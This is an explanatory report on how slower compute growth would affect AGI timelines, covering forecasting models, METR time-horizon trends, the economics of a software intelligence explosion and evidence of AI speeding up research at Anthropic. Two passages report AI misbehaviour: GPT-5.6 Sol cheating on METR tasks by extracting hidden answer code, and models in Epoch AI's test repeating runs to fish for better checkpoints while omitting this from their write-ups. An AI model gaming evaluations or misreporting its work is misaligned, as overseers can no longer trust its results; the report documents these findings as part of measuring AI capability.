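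If only one developer runs short of chips, it may lose customers and researchers to rivals that have more, and with them the money and skill it needs to recover. This risk would be smaller in a worldwide shortage, because its rivals would also have less to offer.

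## How much would slower compute growth delay AGI?

If compute grew more slowly for every developer, AGI would probably arrive later. To estimate how much later, forecasters need a rule for predicting how a change in compute growth would affect what AI can do. They have tried several since 2020, with mixed results.

### Cotra, Davidson and AI 2027

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used "biological anchors" to guess how much compute it would take to train AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's central estimate was that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. The highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, was a guess at all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and projected when a developer could afford enough compute. The median date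 was around 2050, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, which is close to the roughly 30% that Epoch AI measures. The assumption about algorithms was much too cautious. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, while Epoch AI finds that it falls to a third every year. Over five years, halving every 2.5 years gives a fourfold gain, while the faster rate gives a 243-fold gain. Spending also rose faster than Cotra expected. Using newer trends in the same kind of model moves the central date about twenty years earlier, to around 2030, even though the assumption about the price of compute was nearly right.

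Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the work in hardware and software research, so chips and algorithms improve faster and the next AI systems can take over more. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI in the model usually goes from slightly speeding up research to replacing researchers within a few years. The software half of the loop may have started, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found faster progress at the company and attributed most of it to AI. There is less evidence that the hardware half has started. AI seems to have shortened the time needed to design Jalapeño, but not the months needed to manufacture it.

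The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about 20 million. Other measures have lagged behind the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

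The group's later model forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. At first the authors used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put uplift at 2 in August 2026, expected uplift minus 1 to double every five months, and set the threshold at 20:

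log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date in spring 2028. The full model also tracks compute, and the AI Futures Project has explained that slower growth in compute and staff in later years is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates. The model leaves out any speed-up in chip design or production from AI. One author, Brendan Halstead, thinks including it would make a slow final stretch of five years or more quite unlikely.

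These forecasts have moved a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said after METR's findings at Anthropic that they expected AI to outperform a company's whole human research staff sometime in 2027. That change, in November, came from evidence about AI doing research, not from news about chips. If the new date is right, a compute slowdown that begins in 2028 or 2029 will come too late to matter.

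### From compute growth to task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a simple rule for the size of the delay, using four quantities: time horizon *Y*, training compute *C*, experimental compute *E*, and algorithmic gain *A*. All growth rates below are logarithmic, so fourfold growth counts as twice as fast as twofold growth.

They begin by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

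*Y* = F(*A* × *C*)

Their next assumption, from the economics of innovation, is that algorithms improve at a speed that depends on experimental compute and on how much researchers have already discovered:

yearly increase in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

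growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E*

If experimental compute stopped growing, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, but ever more slowly.

Let *e* be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth of the time horizon is then *e* times the growth of effective compute, which is the growth of *C* plus the growth of *A*. If developers give fixed shares of their research compute to training and to experiments, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total, and everything collapses into one line:

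growth of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this is only possible if *e* is also constant. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues put *e* at about 0.454 and *λ* ÷ *β* at about 0.95. Doubling effective compute then lets an AI agent handle tasks about 37% longer, so doubling task length takes 4.6 times the effective compute. The multiplier in the last equation is 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. If research compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon should double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured.

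### Thirty data points

To test whether *e* is constant, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They chose two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes by much the same method. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

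On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points had an R² of 0.906 after removing the average for each family and benchmark. The trend flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the smaller models got far more text per parameter than the largest and used their compute less efficiently. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

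This is decent support for a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. The same data give an estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year (95% confidence interval about 2-fold to 37-fold), close to Epoch AI's threefold.

The evidence from OpenAI's history is weaker still, because any two steady trends look proportional whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both rose steadily between 2018 and 2025, but so did its staff and revenue.

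Some flattening remained even after the correction. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the fit improved to 0.972. On the curve, each doubling of task length takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last, so more of the required growth falls in the years when compute grows slowly. This lengthens the forecast delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

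### Why harder tasks slip more

The main forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 continues at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On this path, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

One-month tasks at 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability they arrive seven years later than on the old trend. An AI agent always reaches 80% reliability on a given task length later than it reaches 50%, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute has slowed. The same reasoning applies to longer tasks. For any milestone that was due after the slowdown begins,

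delay = years from the slowdown to the original date × (old growth ÷ new growth − 1)

If the growth rate of compute halves, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins comes one year late, and one due five years after comes five years late. Milestones due before the slowdown aren't delayed.

The formula also shows that the assumed slowdown is severe. If one-month tasks were due one or two years after compute began to slow, a four-year delay means that compute then grows only a fifth to a third as fast as before, or 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year instead of fourfold. That is not much more than better chips would provide on a flat budget.

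As a milder case, suppose an agent can do 16-hour tasks when compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year. Compute then doubles once a year instead of twice, so the doubling time of the agent's time horizon rises from seven months to fourteen. Reaching tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires 3.4 more doublings, which would take about 47 months instead of 24. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates.

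| Compute growth per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | Time from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 24 months |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 30 months |
| 2.5-fold | 11 months | 36 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 47 months |
| 1.5-fold | 24 months | 81 months |
| 1.3-fold | 37 months | 125 months |

Slowing annual compute growth from fourfold to threefold would delay AGI by only six months, whereas slowing it from 1.5-fold to 1.3-fold would delay it by more than three and a half years. The forecast delay therefore depends far more on whether spending keeps rising at all than on whether it rises quickly or very quickly.

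OpenAI's plans suggest that its compute growth will slow only slightly before 2028. The company expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027. If compute per watt also rises by a third each year, as it has recently, OpenAI's compute will grow 3.3-fold a year, and its doubling time will lengthen from seven months to about eight.

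### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

An estimate based on when spending stops growing implies a much longer slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) compared the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 far faster ones planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. Over those four years, the peak speed of the largest training system grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, while its cost rose about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably require AI to have become a transformative commercial success first.

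Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as chips improve, by about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. By the delay formula, a milestone due one year after the slowdown would arrive almost three years late.

Other forecasters commenting on Nesov's essay disputed the size of the drop. One expected chip production to keep growing 30% a year and performance per unit of chip area to grow 20% a year, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Another thought most of Nvidia's profit margin might disappear by 2030. Nesov replied that removing all the avoidable profit would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

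Nesov also expected slow progress because developers would run out of natural text to train on at about the same time as they ran out of money. Another reason was that training models to reason on problems with checkable answers might only bring out abilities they had already gained from text. Later measurements make this second reason less convincing, at least for software tasks.

### What the rule leaves out

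Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. In an appendix, they add human researchers, weighting labour at about two-thirds and compute at one-third. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the time horizon would grow about 45% more slowly, instead of 50%. In the worked example, AI would be able to do one-month tasks after 43 months instead of 47. A slump that cut spending on chips would probably cut hiring too, which would bring the result back towards the simple rule.

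AI systems that do research could make a bigger difference than human hires, because a developer can add them much faster. With the same weights, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to offset a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. The main forecast assumes that neither human nor AI labour can speed up algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion (self-accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips). The forecast is explicitly limited to the period before such an explosion begins.

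*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra AI labour at Anthropic has roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson, who also wrote the 2023 model, takes this as evidence against the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck, but thinks the bottleneck could still appear later.

The rule also leaves out a transition period. Algorithmic progress would not slow as soon as compute growth did, because researchers would still have many untested ideas and could use their chips more carefully. If algorithms at first kept improving at the old rate while compute growth halved, the doubling time would rise from seven months to about nine, then gradually approach fourteen as algorithmic progress slowed. Whitfill and colleagues expect the adjustment to be fairly quick. One of Nesov's readers guessed that if compute and hiring both stopped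 growing, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. By that estimate, a compute slowdown in 2029 would not be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

Developers could reduce the delay further by giving final training runs a larger share of their chips. Suppose these runs take 10% of research compute, and total research compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. A developer could still quadruple its final run each year for two years by raising its share to 20% and then 40%. By the same equations, the time horizon would double every ten or eleven months during those two years. Quadrupling the run again in the third year would take 80% of research compute, and experiments would have to shrink.

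All these corrections shorten the estimated delay, but the bend in the Llama and Qwen data lengthens it. The published figures could be several years too high or too low, even if compute slows exactly as expected.

### METR's faster trend

The forecast starts from a seven-month doubling time, but METR's newer measurements show much faster doubling among recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-tested 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days for 2019–2025 as a whole, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

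The choice of tasks affects these numbers a great deal. The new set raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut one version of GPT-4's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If time horizons double every seven months, GPT-5's revision equals more than four months of progress. The new set has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

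By June, scoring rules affected a model's measured time horizon more than a year of progress did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable.

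METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the first results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, it would have reached a working week around August 2027. It did so at least nine months earlier, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

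Faster compute growth can't explain the acceleration. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, about twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale, while OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Either the same increase in compute now lengthens time horizons more than it used to, or something else is now driving progress.

One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that developers were getting a temporary boost by spending a larger share of their compute on it, and that the pace would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once that share was large. The November figures don't show a fall yet. If the essay is right, the doubling time could return to seven months without a chip shortage, and someone might wrongly blame hardware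 for the slowdown.

The slowdown matters less than which trend continues. The table starts with 40-hour tasks in November 2026 and compares steady compute growth with a growth rate that halves at the start of 2029. It assumes the time horizon responds immediately and proportionally.

| Length of task | 7-month doubling, no slowdown | 7-month doubling, slowdown | 3.6-month doubling, no slowdown | 3.6-month doubling, slowdown |
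|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | early 2028 | early 2028 | mid-2027 | mid-2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | early 2030 | spring 2031 | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | early 2032 | early 2035 | mid-2029 | early 2030 |

Slower compute growth delays ten-year tasks by about three years on the slower trend and about seven months on the faster one, where it doesn't affect the shorter tasks. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found for one-month tasks disappears on both trends because AI is already much further along than they expected.

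### How long a task is AGI?

No one knows which time horizon would correspond to AGI, or whether any would. AI Futures moved away from time horizons partly for this reason, even though it was only trying to predict when an automated programmer would arrive. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or almost two years on the trend of one doubling every seven months.

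Some of METR's newest tasks call for judgement, and AI does much worse on them. When models designed new AI tests for METR to use, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

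In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and actual use with data OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the 80% time horizon extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models at the start of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

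The comparison has problems. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's capabilities index instead of using METR's direct measurements. Anthropic has not published similar data and may be further ahead, and some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff set may have been impossible for anyone. But if real work is the better guide to AGI, a compute slowdown would delay AGI much more than METR's trend suggests. Going from 12 minutes to a working month takes 9.7 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach that point in spring 2032, and halving compute growth at the start of 2029 would push that back to the second half of 2035. If each takes 3.6 months, the delay would again be only about seven months. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast from METR's trend, which makes the longer delay more likely.

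## Can AI research speed up without more chips?

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a developer may be able to improve its models faster without buying more chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for still better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), conservatively estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to run a given AI workload to about a third each year. At that rate, chips that can run 10,000 AI researchers today could run 270,000 in three years. This feedback loop could become a software intelligence explosion, a possibility that the forecasts of a compute slowdown leave out.

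The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster might spend most of their time waiting for it. The dispute is about how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with this formula:

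research effort = (*γ* × *K*^((*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*))^(*σ* ÷ (*σ* − 1))

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *γ* is the weight on compute. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps research output. If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

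The table shows what extra labour achieves when the two weights are equal and compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | none |

The difference between 0.5 and 0.8 matters a lot for AGI. Acceleration is limited at both values, but a 16-fold increase in effort could at first produce a year of algorithmic progress in about three weeks.

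An explosion also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu use an equation much like the one behind the compute-slowdown forecasts:

yearly increase in *A* ∝ *A*^*φ* × (research effort)^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, and a *φ* below 1 means that each further percentage gain takes more effort. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, *L* grows along with *A*. Algorithmic progress then explodes under one of these conditions:

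- *σ* above 1: *φ* + *λ* > 1
- *σ* equal to 1: *φ* + (1 − *γ*) × *λ* > 1
- *σ* below 1: *φ* > 1

The last condition is very hard to meet. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion with no help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The first condition requires *λ* ÷ *β* to be greater than 1. The slowdown forecast put this ratio at about 0.95, close to the threshold, so easy substitution would make an explosion possible but not certain.

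### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from what AI companies bought. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible should follow this rule:

ln(compute per researcher) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. An estimate based on 27 yearly observations of their staff numbers, wages, compute and GPU rental prices put the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (*σ*) at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

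The second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models, so it replaces raw research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

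The same history can give opposite answers depending on whether we count compute or frontier experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys a hundred times as much per researcher. That implies an elasticity of substitution of 2. But if frontier models have grown 200-fold over the same period, each frontier experiment costs 20 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only half as many per researcher. Measured this way, a 20-fold price rise has halved the use of experiments, so the elasticity is about 0.23.

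Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Calculating compute prices another way lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Adding the size of training runs to the regression moved it from 2.58 to below zero, though this should have made no difference if raw compute were the right input.

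### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably wouldn't prevent such an explosion. Low estimates of *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, come mostly from ordinary industries, where the ratio of workers to equipment changes only modestly. Davidson doubts they apply when the number of researchers rises a millionfold. If *σ* were 0.5, with equal weights, an unlimited supply of the best researchers in history could only double the pace of research without more compute, which seems too pessimistic.

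Better researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing promising ideas, finding bugs before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. Davidson argues that researchers must have learned a lot from smaller experiments in the past, because algorithms kept improving even though the largest training runs grew so quickly that developers can't run many more frontier-sized experiments than they used to.

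Small experiments can speed up research without more chips only if their results carry over to large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they often don't. In the first stage of training, algorithmic progress has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so some of the best ideas help only at large scale. But developers may have found such ideas because they expected to keep scaling up. If their chip supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

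Whitfill and Wu add that being good at extrapolating from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion unless AI keeps getting better at it. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute, but that is a one-off gain.

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI replied to both camps in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

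The most direct experiment would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling a team's labour may be too small a change to settle the question, though. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if *σ* is 0.5 and by 46% if *σ* is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. Ten times the labour multiplies effort by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively. Only AI agents make it affordable to give a team that much extra labour, so they are by far the best way to run the experiment.

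### Where chips enter the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 model has three links, and AI progress accelerates by itself if their product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second link then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must make AI research about 15% more productive.

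The current productivity gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so the past average may understate the current gain.

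Chips affect this model in three ways, because developers need them for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the final model. A shortage of any of these can weaken a link. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues describe algorithms that help only up to the level the training compute can support:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If training compute *T* stops growing, capability stops rising once *A* reaches *T*, however many AI researchers the developer has.

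Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats hardware quite differently. His model borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

*R* = (research gain from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

When *R* is above 1, an improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation. More compute speeds up progress without changing *R*, because it strengthens the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether an explosion will happen.

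The time between generations also limits the pace. If *R* is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, the extra progress can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, even with unlimited chips. But the claim that compute doesn't affect *R* holds only in the simplest version. If AI researchers produce ideas faster than the company can test them, a smaller share of the gain reaches the next model and *R* falls. Burtsev accepts that limited experimental capacity could lower *R* in this way.

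*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines only when AI labour can replace human labour, and explicitly leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute. In the paper, as technology improves, each chip does more research and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. This could show whether a lack of human skills would stop an intelligence explosion, but not whether a lack of chips would.

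### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence yet of AI speeding up AI research. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

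METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the central estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic really has sped up more than its rivals, the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or its rivals' models are better tuned to benchmarks.

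METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

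Benchmark progress has sped up before for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found that an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models coincided with more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. One of its four measures, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers hadn't focused on those conditions in training.

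Other evidence is Anthropic's report, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, has used the increase to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. Kwa reasons that if they spent half their time on work other than coding that AI couldn't speed up, and every piece of code required some of that work, their output of code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI helps with the other work too. It could also mean that engineers now write long-winded or unimportant code because AI makes it so easy. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

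Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on the cause of the speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the extra speed must plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the policy's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

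### How much came from extra compute?

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic could also have sped up by running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to, using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

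If AI doubles what researchers can do, they have twice as many ideas to test, so it makes sense to double their compute too. The pace then doubles, with 55% of the gain coming from labour and 45% from compute on a logarithmic scale. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same way gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for extra compute.

On a fixed stock of chips, the same help from AI would have raised the pace only about 1.5-fold (2^0.55) instead of twofold. When judging AI's importance to Anthropic, it is fair to credit AI for the compute too, because the company would have had less use for that compute without AI.

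Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that there was extra compute, and the company's bills suggest that it could have been available. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose about 3.3-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. At the company's earlier growth rate of fourfold a year, it would only have doubled. If research compute grew in proportion to the bill, it ended up about 1.7 times as large as the old trend implied. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress about 26% faster, or a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

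Compute's real contribution was probably smaller. Much of the money went to serving customers, whose demand was also growing quickly, and Anthropic may have paid a premium for some of the chips. If compute was hard to obtain, the company would have bought less than the amount the formula gives, and compute would explain less for that reason too. A third is therefore a reasonable upper guess, which leaves AI's direct help as the largest single cause.

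Anthropic's speed-up is a poor test of whether compute is a bottleneck, because the company's stock of chips kept growing. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. But a company that keeps buying compute may never notice a limit that would stop one with a fixed supply. AI progress also helps pay for those purchases. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier developers grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

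With a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers would also compete with their own experiments for computing power. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer that had fully automated its research should use 55% of its research chips to run the automated researchers. Having only the other 45% for experiments would slow progress by about 30% (0.45^0.45 ≈ 0.70). To make up for that loss, the automated researchers would have to contribute nearly as much as the entire human staff.

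### A test with a fixed budget

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project with a limited supply of chips (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 64 GPUs for about two days. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

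Sol at first appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. Epoch AI corrected for the slowdown and put the figure at 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. The full report by Owen (2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which is no useful improvement.

Both models also wasted compute. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but hardly mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. A person would have to check every result before using it, which would offset some of the time AI saves.

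Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty lay in implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports the same gap between engineering and research. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

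These tests suggest that a shortage of chips wasn't the models' main limitation. A human team had found a much better method, and the models spent part of their budget on uninformative runs. A better AI researcher could do more with the same 3,000 hours, which supports Davidson's argument about getting more from each experiment. However, the tests never varied the compute, so they don't measure the elasticity between labour and compute.

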